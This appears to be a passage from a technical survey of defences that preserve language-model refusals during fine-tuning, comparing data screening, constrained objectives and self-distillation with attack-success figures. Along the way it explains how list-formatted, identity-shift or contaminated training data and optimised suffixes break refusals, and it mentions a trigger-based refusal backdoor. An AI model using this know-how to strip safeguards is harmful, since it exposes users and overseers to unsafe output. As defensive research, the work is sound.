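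The examples the team had picked were all lists or bullet points. To test whether the format mattered, the team took 100 random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the content had barely changed and a filter for harmful content would have no reason to flag it. The team suggested that the model may learn from such data to open with something other than "I'm sorry", which fits the first-tokens account of why refusals weaken.

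Maths questions from Alpaca did similar damage (56.3%), and so did 100 random problems from GSM8K (41.0%). But Cao and colleagues found that maths mostly left refusals intact in newer models, so the list of risky formats may be partly specific to Llama-2.

Moderation scores carry some information about harmless-looking data. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked Dolly's examples by Llama Guard's estimated probability of harm instead of using its yes-or-no verdict. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples gave an ASR of 82.5% on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, compared with 37.0% for a random 1,000. But the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples gave 66.8%, so a low moderation score did not indicate that the data was safe.

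### Scoring what training would do

Gradient scores estimate an example's effect on the model directly. One training step on an example z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where ℓ is the loss and η the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on some other example z′ then falls by

η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′).

If z′ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a large positive value means that training on z also teaches the model to give that answer. He and colleagues averaged the gradients of ten such harmful examples, and separately those of the same ten requests with safe answers. Their score is

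g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe,

where g(z) is the example's own gradient, scaled to a standard length and computed over the first ten tokens of the answer. The second term turned out to be essential. Without it, the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did about as much damage as the 100 highest-scoring ones (ASR of 53.1% and 46.6%). With it, the lowest gave 3.8% and the highest 66.5%.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, needed only one harmful request and no answers. They measured the model's safety by the first word of its reply: S is the raw score for "I", as in "I cannot", minus the raw score for "Sure". The harmfulness of a training example x is

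g(∇L(x)) · ∇S,

where L is the ordinary training loss and g stands for whatever the training algorithm does to a gradient before using it. Because training moves the weights against ∇L, a positive result means that learning x would lower S and push the model towards "Sure". The team proved that, at a small learning rate, a version of this score averaged over the whole course of training approximates how much safer the model would be if it had never seen x. In practice, they compute it once, on the model as it was before training.

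*GradShield* is meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The company first trains on all the data and tests the model for safety. If the model fails, the company scores the training examples, fits one or two bell curves to the scores to choose a threshold, and retrains without the examples the threshold excludes. It can repeat this with new thresholds, and it rejects the job if no threshold produces a model that passes.

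A third approach learns the scores. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, gave every training example an adjustable weight and searched for the weights w that solve

minimise L_safe(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning on weighted data. The outer problem is to choose the weights so that the resulting model, θ*, also fits a trusted set of safe examples. The full algorithm trains two copies of the model, one on both datasets and one on the weighted data alone. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second does, the example probably conflicts with the safe data, and the algorithm lowers its weight. The developer then keeps the highest-weighted examples. The team left out the second copy in its experiments to save computing.

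Zhang, Zhou and colleagues avoided gradients altogether. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtracted the model's average representation of the refusals from that of the harmful answers. The result is a compliance direction v. A training example's score is

[h(target answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v,

where h is the average representation of an answer at the layer that best separates complying from refusing. A high score means that the target answer is more compliant than the model's own would have been. Generating an answer to every prompt is slow, so in practice the team replaced the second term with the representation of the prompt's last token.

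### Results on contaminated data

Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 examples of three other kinds: direct answers to harmful questions, toxic conversations people wrote to test a chatbot, and "identity-shift" examples, which contain nothing toxic but teach the model to see itself as obedient. The table gives the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on each mixture.

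| Method | Harmful answers | Toxic conversations | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Added refusals | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| SEAL | 98% | 15% | not reported |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard caught most of the openly harmful answers but missed much of the identity-shift data, as expected, because it looks for harmful text. Adding refusals worked much better on the identity-shift data than on the openly harmful data. Alssum and colleagues got much better results from added refusals on openly harmful data, perhaps because they used more of them or a different starting model. Only GradShield did well in all three columns. It also worked with heavier contamination, but needed more than one round of filtering. With half the data harmful, ASR was 26% after one round and 1% after two.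 With 90% harmful, it was 95% after one round and 25% after two.

Screening and added refusals can also work together. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to harmful requests with those of a model given ordinary SFT on the same contaminated data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers 69% of the time with screening, 64% with added refusals, and 77% with both.

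### Results on harmless data

The gains are smaller and less certain when the data contains nothing harmful. With 10% of a benign dataset removed, SEAL's answers to harmful requests won 52.6% of comparisons with ordinary SFT, while random removal won 53.5%. SEAL did a little better than random removal on two other tests, but Shen and colleagues called the improvement slight.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% from 10,000 examples each of Alpaca and Dolly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 11.0% on DirectHarm4 before fine-tuning. Filtering lowered its ASR after Alpaca training from 61.8% to 32.5%, and after Dolly training from 80.5% to 47.0%, which reversed about 58% and 48% of the increase caused by fine-tuning. With filtering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct nearly returned to its original ASR after Alpaca training (14.3%, against 12.8%) but remained at 60.0% after Dolly training.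 The paper's figures for Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly are less reliable, since two of the rows repeat Llama-3 rows digit for digit.

This experiment also lacks a comparison with removing 20% of the data at random, which is a serious omission because training on less data can preserve safety by itself. When Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of a contaminated dataset, a random selection improved safety as much as SEAL's did (15.2%, against 14.2% to 14.5%). SEAL's selection improved safety more than a random one only when they kept 80%.

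The examples a filter keeps may matter as much as those it removes. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on only the 1,000 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples, it became safer than the original model, with an ASR of 1.5%. In a separate study that used a similar score, the low-risk Dolly examples include two answers that are nearly refusals, one explaining that a computer model does not dream and one declining to give a personal opinion. The benefit of screening may come partly from raising the share of such answers, which would make it more similar to adding refusals than it first appears.

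### Using one model's scores to train another

That separate study, also named *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), examines whether a developer can score a dataset once and reuse the result. The team scored examples with three aligned models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, they found the three layers that most influence refusal, recorded the representations of 100 unsafe answers and 100 safe ones, and summarised each group by its 16 main directions. An example's risk is the share of its representation (by squared length) that lies along the unsafe directions, minus the share along the safe ones, averaged over the three models.

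They then removed the riskiest fifth of each dataset and trained four models that had not been used in the scoring. Each cell gives two ASRs on HarmBench, the first after training on Alpaca and the second after training on Dolly.

| Model trained | No filtering | Random fifth removed | Riskiest fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 76.0 / 78.5% | 70.2 / 73.1% | 23.5 / 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.0 / 42.5% | 36.8 / 34.8% | 14.7 / 16.1% |
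| Gemma-2-27B | 51.3 / 63.2% | 49.2 / 49.8% | 23.8 / 18.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.1 / 38.4% | 29.3 / 29.3% | 11.5 / 11.6% |

This is the best evidence that screening harmless data does more than shrink the dataset. The benefit was smaller on Code-Alpaca, where the attack success rate (ASR) was between 27% and 47%, 7 to 11 points lower than with random removal. Screening also helped on the much larger Llama-3-70B, but ASR after training on Dolly was still 37.8%, compared with 64.8% with random removal.

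Averaging three models works better than using one because it reduces the effect of each model's biases. Wu, Qi and colleagues compared the fifth of the data that each single model rated riskiest. The overlap they report implies that two models typically agreed on about two-thirds of the flagged examples in Alpaca and three-fifths in Dolly, well above the one-fifth expected by chance. But each model also had its own biases. In Dolly, for example, Mistral flagged many information-extraction tasks, while Gemma-2 flagged summaries. Requiring all three models to agree worked much worse than averaging, and adding a fourth model to the average hardly helped.

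Scores from a single model often transfer to other models too, though less reliably. The 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat raised ASR in Llama-3-8B to 57.0%, against 25.9% for random examples, and in Gemma-7B to 49.3%, against 34.2%. Another model's scores sometimes work better than those of the model about to be trained. When Wu, Qi and colleagues filtered Dolly with the gradient score of He and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B ended at 18.8% with another model's scores and 29.1% with its own, while Phi-3-medium ended at 47.1% with another model's scores and 27.8% with its own.

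In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on a much larger scale. They used the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular general-purpose training set, by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe answers. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained small models from three families on the rest. Their safety test was harder than most because each harmful request included a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. ASR fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe left ASR almost unchanged, at 47.3%, 39% and 46%.

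The examples that Reddy and colleagues removed look innocuous. They include maths solutions in which code crashed, arithmetic problems told as stories, and simple requests to write a function. The team suggested that very direct answers may reinforce a model's habit of complying immediately, but stressed that they had not shown these features to be the cause.

### What screening costs

The scores differ enormously in how much labelled material they need.

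| Score | Safety-related material | Computing needed to score the data |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of greatest variation | 100 labelled examples to set the threshold | One forward pass |
| Similarity to harmful gradients | 10 harmful requests, each with a harmful and a safe answer | One forward and backward pass |
| SEAL's learned weights | About 50,000 to 112,000 trusted examples | 14 to 20 hours of extra training |
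| GradShield | One harmful request, and a safety test | About one pass of training |
| Compliance direction | 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal | One forward pass |
| Consensus of three models | 100 such requests, and 110 harmless ones that sound harmful | One forward pass through each model |

A forward pass only runs the model over the text. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, normally adds about twice as much computation. To screen 14,000 Dolly examples for fine-tuning Gemma-2-27B, Wu, Qi and colleagues needed 64 minutes with their three smaller models, 503 minutes with the gradient score of He and colleagues, and 835 minutes with SEAL. Gradient scoring can be faster. Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips by using a tiny model and computing gradients for only its last four layers, although they compared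 the data with 43,469 unsafe answers.

GradShield adds no cost beyond the safety test if the first model passes. If it fails, the company also pays for the scoring and a second round of training. The paper does not address data written to defeat the safety test, such as harmful text in a cipher.

The remaining drawback is that screening removes task data, though the effect appears to be small on broad instruction sets. Wu, Qi and colleagues found that removing a fifth of Alpaca or Dolly lowered the models' scores for general helpfulness by about half a point. With GradShield, accuracy on two sets of science questions was two to three points lower than with no defence. Screening is harder for narrow tasks. If a developer wants a model that writes numbered lists, a detector that treats lists as risky will remove the examples that teach the task.

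Leaving only the risky passages of an example out of the loss should waste less training data than removing the whole example, and Wu, Qi and colleagues found it about as safe on average. But in one case, where the task was to extract the names of a venture capital firm's partners, their method masked several of the names.

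## Changing the training objective

Leaving risky passages out of the loss is already a small change to the training objective. Most methods of this kind go further and add a term that penalizes differences between the fine-tuned model and the aligned one. They leave the task examples unchanged and differ in what the penalty applies to: all of the model's predictions, the first words of its answers, a short list of refusal words, or its weights.

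### A penalty on changed predictions

Written token by token, the plain loss is

L_task = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ),

where p_θ(yₜ) is the probability that the model in training gives to the t-th token of the target answer. The simplest addition penalises any change in the model's predictions:

L = L_task + λ Σₜ KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref).

Here p_ref is a frozen copy of the aligned model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula needs no safety labels.

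The choice of λ matters greatly. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and the aligned model gives the target token a probability of 0.01. Plain SFT would push that probability towards 1. With λ = 1, the loss and the penalty balance at a probability of about 0.28, so the model never learns to produce the token reliably. With λ = 0.1, they balance above 0.99, so the penalty hardly restrains the model.

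The penalty applies only to the training data, which in benign fine-tuning contains no harmful requests. It therefore protects refusals only indirectly, if keeping the model's predictions stable on benign text such as recipes also keeps them stable on harmful requests. The penalty also makes the model slower to learn anything the aligned model would not have written, including much of what the developer wants to teach.

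In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added a KL penalty while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic (the AGNEWS dataset), with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 73.0% with the penalty and 95.0% with plain supervised fine-tuning, and task accuracy barely changed. They found that a weak penalty failed to preserve refusals, while a strong one stopped the model from learning the task.

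### Constrained SFT: holding back the first tokens

If refusal depends mostly on how an answer opens, a developer can concentrate the constraint there. Qi and colleagues, who put forward the first-tokens account, designed constrained SFT to do this:

L = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log [p_θ(yₜ)/p_ref(yₜ)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The formula is easier to understand through its gradient, which is the ordinary SFT gradient for each token multiplied by a weight:

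wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ log [p_θ(yₜ)/p_ref(yₜ)]).

At the start the two models agree, so every weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As a target token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model, its weight falls towards zero, and a larger βₜ makes it fall sooner. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as it was, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that, so the model learns new openings very slowly but can still learn new content in the rest of the response.

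Constrained SFT worked well for Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data. After training on dialogue summaries, ASR was 23.4% with plain SFT and 3.2% with the constraint. After training on database queries, it was 15.4% and 3.2%. The constraint lowered task scores by less than two points in both cases. On GSM8K it lowered accuracy more, from 41.7% to 37.4%, and there was little harm to prevent because ASR was only 3.3% with plain SFT. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, ASR was 88.9% with plain SFT and 4.6% with the constraint.

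### PACT: protecting selected words

PACT, the main proposal of Wang and colleagues, protects particular words wherever they occur in an answer. To find them, the team had an aligned model answer harmful prompts, then compared its prediction for every token of those answers with that of its base version. Each token v in the vocabulary gets a score

d(v) = average of [p_aligned(v) − p_base(v)]

over all positions and prompts, and the 50 highest-scoring tokens become the "safety tokens". For Qwen2.5-7B they include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. When the team raised the scores of these 50 tokens at every step, the base model's ASR fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising random tokens left it at 35.0%. A model pushed towards "I cannot" at every step might refuse almost anything, though, so this test says little about whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless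 ones.

PACT's loss is

L = L_task + (λ/T) Σₜ Σ_v q(v) log [q(v)/p̃_θ(v)],

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and v runs over the safety tokens only. The distribution p̃_θ is the trained model's prediction restricted to those tokens, and q is the aligned model's, restricted in the same way and weighted by d(v). The penalty leaves the rest of the vocabulary largely free, so it should slow the task less than a full KL penalty. Because only q carries the weights, the penalty also pulls the model slightly beyond the aligned model, towards the most refusal-like words. This may be why some models trained with PACT ended up safer than they started.

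On contaminated data, the aligned model is a poor guide to its own refusals. Once it has read the start of a harmful answer, it often predicts more of the same. PACT therefore blends its predictions for the full text with the ones it makes when the prompt is hidden:

z = (1 − c) z_full + c z_hidden,

where z stands for the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The rule for choosing c keeps it between 0.27 and 0.73 over the opening tokens, and c then shrinks towards zero.

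This blending contributed more than the choice of tokens. For Qwen on the news task, restricting the KL penalty to safety tokens lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench only from 73.0% to 69.0%. Weighting the tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and hiding the prompt lowered it to 10.5%.

Wang and colleagues also compared PACT with other remedies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again with news articles and 10% harmful data. One was Lisa (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which alternates between training on safety data and on task data, and penalises large weight changes in either phase. Another was SafeGrad (2025), which alters updates that would conflict with safety training.

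| Method | Task accuracy | ASR on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75.9% | 9.5% |
| 500 safe examples added | 90.8% | 84.5% |
| Lisa | 79.4% | 13.5% |
| SafeGrad | 87.2% | 9.0% |
| PACT | 87.8% | 1.0% |

Lisa preserved refusals, but the model learned little of the task. PACT did well on both refusals and the task, and SafeGrad came close. On another safety test, SafeGrad had a slightly lower attack success rate than PACT (1.3% against 2.6%).

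Adding 500 safe examples worked poorly and PACT clearly did better, but the comparison does not show that PACT would beat well-chosen refusals. The examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a relative of the BeaverTails dataset, in which many of the "safe" answers are not refusals. Alssum and colleagues got far lower ASRs by mixing in refusals, although on a model they had aligned themselves.

PACT also needs harmful prompts and the base model's weights. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) describes a simpler related method called safety token regularization. It takes its tokens from stock refusal phrases and constrains their raw scores during training.

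### AsFT: limiting changes to the weights

AsFT, short for Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning, constrains the weights themselves. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version. The difference, d, is the direction in which alignment moved the weights. They then split each weight change ΔW into a part along d and a part at right angles to it, and penalised only the part at right angles:

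L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖², where C⊥ = I − d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ.

Suppose a model had only two weights, d pointed along the first, and fine-tuning changed the weights by (0.3, 0.4). The penalty would be λ × 0.4², or 0.16λ. The change of 0.3 along d would add nothing to it.

The team argues that a model can move some way along d without becoming unsafe, whereas training on harmful data moves it at right angles to d. Llama-2-7B-Chat did stay safe about 13 times further along d than along the direction of harmful training. But in a space of millions of weights, almost any change is nearly at right angles to a given direction. The random changes that the team used for comparison had a cosine similarity of only 0.0085 with d, so more than 99.99% of their squared length was in the part at right angles to d, which AsFT penalises. AsFT may therefore work mainly by limiting how far the weights move overall, which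 would slow nearly all learning, harmful or not.

AsFT's developers tested it by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 news examples, 10% of them harmful. The share of harmful answers was 17.6% with plain SFT, 16.8% with added safety examples and 4.0% with AsFT, and task accuracy was the same in all three cases. On clean data, the share was only slightly lower with AsFT (1.6%) than with plain SFT (2.4%).

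Yang and colleagues also compared AsFT at different learning rates with two methods that rely on safety data. Bianchi and colleagues' method adds safety examples to the training data. BEA trains the model to refuse harmful requests when a secret trigger is present, then adds the trigger when the model is in use. Both methods kept the share of harmful answers low only within a narrow range of learning rates, and the share rose quickly outside it. AsFT kept it low over a wider range. This may be because a higher learning rate moves the weights further and AsFT's penalty grows with the square of that distance, whereas the effect of a fixed set of refusals doesn't automatically grow.

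AsFT performed less well when another team tested it. Wang and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. Each cell gives task accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 / 7.0% | 73.4 / 9.5% | 42.8 / 16.0% | 73.5 / 0.0% |
| Plain SFT | 81.7 / 94.5% | 75.6 / 87.0% | 46.4 / 77.0% | 75.7 / 86.0% |
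| Constrained SFT | 56.0 / 80.0% | 77.6 / 78.5% | 43.7 / 34.5% | 78.6 / 42.5% |
| AsFT | 80.5 / 48.0% | 78.1 / 95.0% | 43.6 / 7.0% | 73.6 / 87.0% |
| PACT | 80.9 / 29.5% | 75.8 / 0.0% | 44.2 / 4.0% | 79.8 / 14.5% |

AsFT worked very well on the smallest model but made Llama-3.1 less safe than plain SFT did. Constrained SFT did not improve Qwen's maths and still left it mostly unsafe. The settings may explain some of these results. These runs took about 7,500 training steps, six times as many as the main AsFT experiments, and a team seldom tunes rival methods as carefully as its own. Even so, a developer could not have predicted from the original papers which models would stay safe.

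*Safety Anchor* attributes such failures more generally to redundancy in large models, which lets harmful training bypass limits on their internal workings. The paper therefore proposes constraining only the last step of the model's computation.

Most of this evidence concerns contaminated data. In the one test of PACT on clean data, plain SFT raised Qwen's ASR on HarmBench only slightly, from 7.0% to 8.0%. PACT lowered it to 6.0% but reduced task accuracy by 2.3 points. The evaluation covered only ASR and task accuracy, so it does not show whether PACT causes over-refusal.

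### Six objectives on harmless data

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives on benign data while holding the data, model and other settings fixed. Besides plain SFT and a KL penalty, they tested two methods that learn from pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a preferred answer y⁺ more probable relative to a rejected answer y⁻. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a similar comparison to the ordinary loss:

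L = L_task − λ log σ(log p_θ(y⁺) − log p_θ(y⁻)).

The rejected answers included unsafe ones, so both methods used safety labels. The remaining two objectives change the prompt. Conditional fine-tuning puts a "safe" or "unsafe" marker before it, and inoculation prompting gives half of the training prompts an added instruction to misbehave.

The ranking of the objectives depended on how long training lasted. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, all six gave similar ASRs, and the choice of model mattered more than the objective. By 400,000 tokens, the objective mattered more. Vulnerability had risen fastest with SFT and DPO, and ORPO had the lowest ASR. But models learned the task slowly with ORPO. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an ASR of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0% with ORPO, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% with inoculation prompting. Reducing ASR by 0.6 points would rarely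 justify losing 13.5 points of accuracy.

The averages over all training lengths give less support to the paper's conclusion that KL penalties limit vulnerability. On GSM8K, ASR averaged 11.5% with the KL penalty and 8.5% with plain SFT. On engineering, legal and cybersecurity questions, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. The KL penalty may have been too weak, since its λ was only 0.001. The paper also prints the penalty with a minus sign, which would reward the model for drifting and is presumably a misprint. Even so, a penalty can apparently stabilise one kind of behaviour without protecting refusals. Plain SFT raised narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic answers to personality questions at the largest budgets, while models trained with the KL penalty or ORPO showed no measurable rise.

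ORPO's good result also depends on which answers the trainer marks as preferred. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four aligned models and found that ORPO was the most effective at making them unsafe.

### A defence that backfired on harmless data

Vaccine, which Huang, Hu and Liu proposed in 2024, trains a model to perform well even when something disturbs its internal representations h:

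minimise over θ: max L(θ; h + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

At each step, Vaccine finds the small disturbance ε that raises the loss most, then updates the weights with that disturbance in place. It is designed for the original safety training, where the loss measures how well the model refuses. Training against disturbances should make refusals harder to undo.

*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop study, applied several defences during fine-tuning on entirely benign medical and financial data. These included Vaccine; Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), which Alssum and colleagues also tested; and RepNoise, which tries to remove harmful information from a model's representations. The model's attack success rate (ASR) was 4.5% before fine-tuning.

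| Method | ASR, medical data | ASR, finance data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning | 4.0% | 2.0% |

The study attributes this to Vaccine's use of the task loss to choose the direction of its disturbances. Without harmful examples in the data, nothing ties that direction to safety, and the disturbances push the model's representations towards harmful behaviour. The training may then reinforce answering harmful requests instead of refusing them, as it was meant to.

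SAP is Safety-Aware Probing, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*. It uses 50 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer, to find a small weight change ΔW_harm that would make the model less safe. It then adds a disturbance V to the model's internal states, chosen to increase

L_task(W + ΔW_harm, V) − L_task(W, V),

and updates the weights W with V in place. When this difference is large, a step towards harm would make the task loss worse, so ordinary training is less likely to take one. The workshop study argues that SAP's probe never activates on benign data, which leaves its disturbances pointing in arbitrary directions. This fits the published algorithm poorly, because SAP recalculates the harmful direction from its stored examples at every step, whatever the task data contains.

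The workshop study's own method also searches for the most damaging disturbance, but it measures damage as the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of a frozen aligned model. It trains the model to keep this divergence small despite the disturbance. A second term penalises changes to the internal representations in the layers that drift most. The search uses the aligned model to determine which direction is unsafe, so the data need not contain anything harmful. The attack success rate ended at or below its starting level on medical, financial and programming data, and the model solved 78% of programming problems, compared with 72% after plain supervised fine-tuning.

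All of the ASRs are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test prompts and a margin of error of about five points around the 14% for plain SFT. On medical data, Vaccine's failure is too large to be chance, but chance could explain the apparent advantage of EWC or RepNoise over plain SFT. Cao and colleagues also found that the random seed alone can change ASR considerably, so the smaller gaps in the table need repeated runs.

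Wu and colleagues also found no such failure. On a set of medical conversations, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 27.3% of the time after plain SFT, 26.1% with Vaccine and 20.8% with SAP. Averaged over three models trained on Alpaca, the figures were 37.4%, 29.2% and 23.1%. However, their models were already unsafe about a third of the time before fine-tuning, so safety had less room to collapse, and their own method, SAP, came out best, just as the workshop study's method did. Differences in the strength of the disturbance, ρ, could also explain the conflict. Vaccine's 99% is good evidence that a defence designed for harmful data can fail badly on harmless data, but not that it usually will. Developers should test any such defence on the benign task.

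### What a new objective costs

Keeping the frozen aligned model in memory takes about 16 GB for eight billion weights at two bytes each. On Llama-3.1-8B, PACT used 34.0 GB, compared with 18.7 GB for plain SFT. Constrained SFT needs only one number per target token from the aligned model, so a developer can calculate these numbers once and store them. A full KL penalty needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which for this model would take up roughly 250 GB per million tokens. LoRA keeps the original weights in memory, so a developer can switch off the added matrices to recover the aligned model without a second copy.

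The extra passes through the model also take time. In tests by Wang and colleagues, constrained SFT took about 1.5 times as long as plain SFT, and PACT 1.6 times. SAP took about 2.5 times as long per step but used less than 2% more memory.

Each penalty also has a weight to tune. PACT worked best at λ = 3 and began to interfere with the task above 5, while AsFT worked between 0.1 and 10. These weights are not comparable across methods because the penalties measure different things. To choose a weight, a developer has to train several models and test each one on harmful prompts, so even a penalty that uses no safety labels needs safety testing to tune.

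The loss in task performance is hardest to predict. A constraint interferes most when the desired answers differ most from the model's own, and plain KL penalties have the same weakness on tasks unlike the model's earlier training. Constrained SFT reduced Llama-2's GSM8K score by about four points in tests by Qi and colleagues, and it eliminated all of Qwen2.5-7B's improvement in tests by Wang and colleagues.

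Customers of hosted fine-tuning services usually cannot use these methods themselves because they cannot change the loss function. Qi and colleagues suggested that providers build constrained objectives into their services.

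## Rewriting the training answers in the model's own words

A penalty limits how far the target answers move the model from its original predictions. A developer can instead replace those answers with ones closer to what the model would have written anyway, so that training on them changes its predictions less.

In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the aligned model rewrites each training answer in its own words before training begins. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can use SDFT if they can also send prompts to the model they are about to train.

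### From reference answer to training answer

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, start from an ordinary training pair, a prompt x and a reference answer y. They show the aligned model both, with the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response", and the model writes a new answer ỹ:

ỹ ∼ p(· | x, y).

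A program then checks the new answer. For maths problems, it extracts the final number from each version and compares them:

y′ = ỹ if the final numbers match, and y′ = y if they do not.

This fallback keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but leaves some answers in their original style. Training then uses the ordinary loss:

L = −Σ log p_θ(y′ | x).

The prompt no longer contains the reference answer, so the model learns to write unaided what it earlier wrote with the answer in view.

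In one GSM8K problem, three people earn $60 washing cars. Lisa earns half of it, Tommy earns half as much as Lisa, and the question is how much more Lisa earned than Tommy. The reference answer has three short lines of working and ends with "The answer is 15." Llama-2-7B-Chat's rewrite opens with "Here is the response:", puts the first two calculations into one sentence and gives the answer as $15. The final numbers match, so the rewrite replaces the reference answer.

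Rewriting can change answers to everyday instructions much more. One Alpaca prompt is a request for three types of machine learning algorithm. The reference answer lists them in one sentence, while the rewrite begins "I can name three types" and gives each type a short paragraph.

A rewritten answer is not quite what the model would have written alone, because the reference influenced it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured this influence on a task of choosing the right software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when shown a reference answer. Seeing the reference moved its predictions by a KL divergence of 0.68, while plain SFT on the references moved them by 1.26. Training on rewritten answers should therefore change the model less than training on the references, but it will still change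 it.

### What rewriting recovered on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is now more than three years old. They sent each model 520 harmful requests and reported the safe rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR). The original model's safe rate was 99.81%. The share of lost safety that rewriting recovered is

(safe rate with rewriting − safe rate with plain SFT) / (original safe rate − safe rate with plain SFT).

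For Dolly, this is (96.35 − 81.73)/(99.81 − 81.73) = 14.62/18.08, or about 81%. For GSM8K, it is 5.00/17.69, or about 28%.

| Training data | Plain SFT | Rewritten answers | Lost safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 81.73% | 96.35% | 81% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 86.54% | 96.15% | 72% |
| LIMA (hand-picked instructions) | 81.35% | 94.42% | 71% |
| OpenFunctions (software calls) | 98.27% | 99.23% | 62% |
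| OpenHermes (mostly GPT-4 answers) | 91.54% | 95.96% | 53% |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 96.73% | 97.88% | 37% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 82.12% | 87.12% | 28% |

The recovered shares for OpenFunctions and MagiCoder mean little, because plain SFT on those sets produced only 9 and 17 unsafe answers. The Dolly figure depends slightly on the wording of the rewriting instruction. The wording quoted above gave a safe rate of 97.31%, which would make the recovered share 86%, while the 96.35% in the table came from a variant.

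The gap between Dolly and GSM8K is too large for wording to explain. It also appeared when the team added strings of characters designed to make models comply, with rewriting recovering 74% of the lost safety on Dolly and 32% on GSM8K.

Longer training may be part of the reason. The Dolly run used 2,000 examples for two passes, or 500 updates. The GSM8K run used the whole training set of about 7,500 problems for five passes, or roughly 4,700 updates. If each rewritten answer still changes the model a little, those changes accumulated over about nine times as many updates in the GSM8K run. But the OpenHermes run took 5,000 updates and recovered 53%, so length can't explain everything.

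The maths rewrites seem to have differed enough from the reference answers to make a difference, judging by the models' helpfulness scores. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to everyday instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The original Llama won 66% of these comparisons, the model after plain SFT on GSM8K won 23%, and the model trained on rewritten answers won 67%. The rewritten maths answers fully restored the model's general helpfulness but little more than a quarter of its lost safety. Distance from the model's own style therefore seems to be only part of what weakens refusals.

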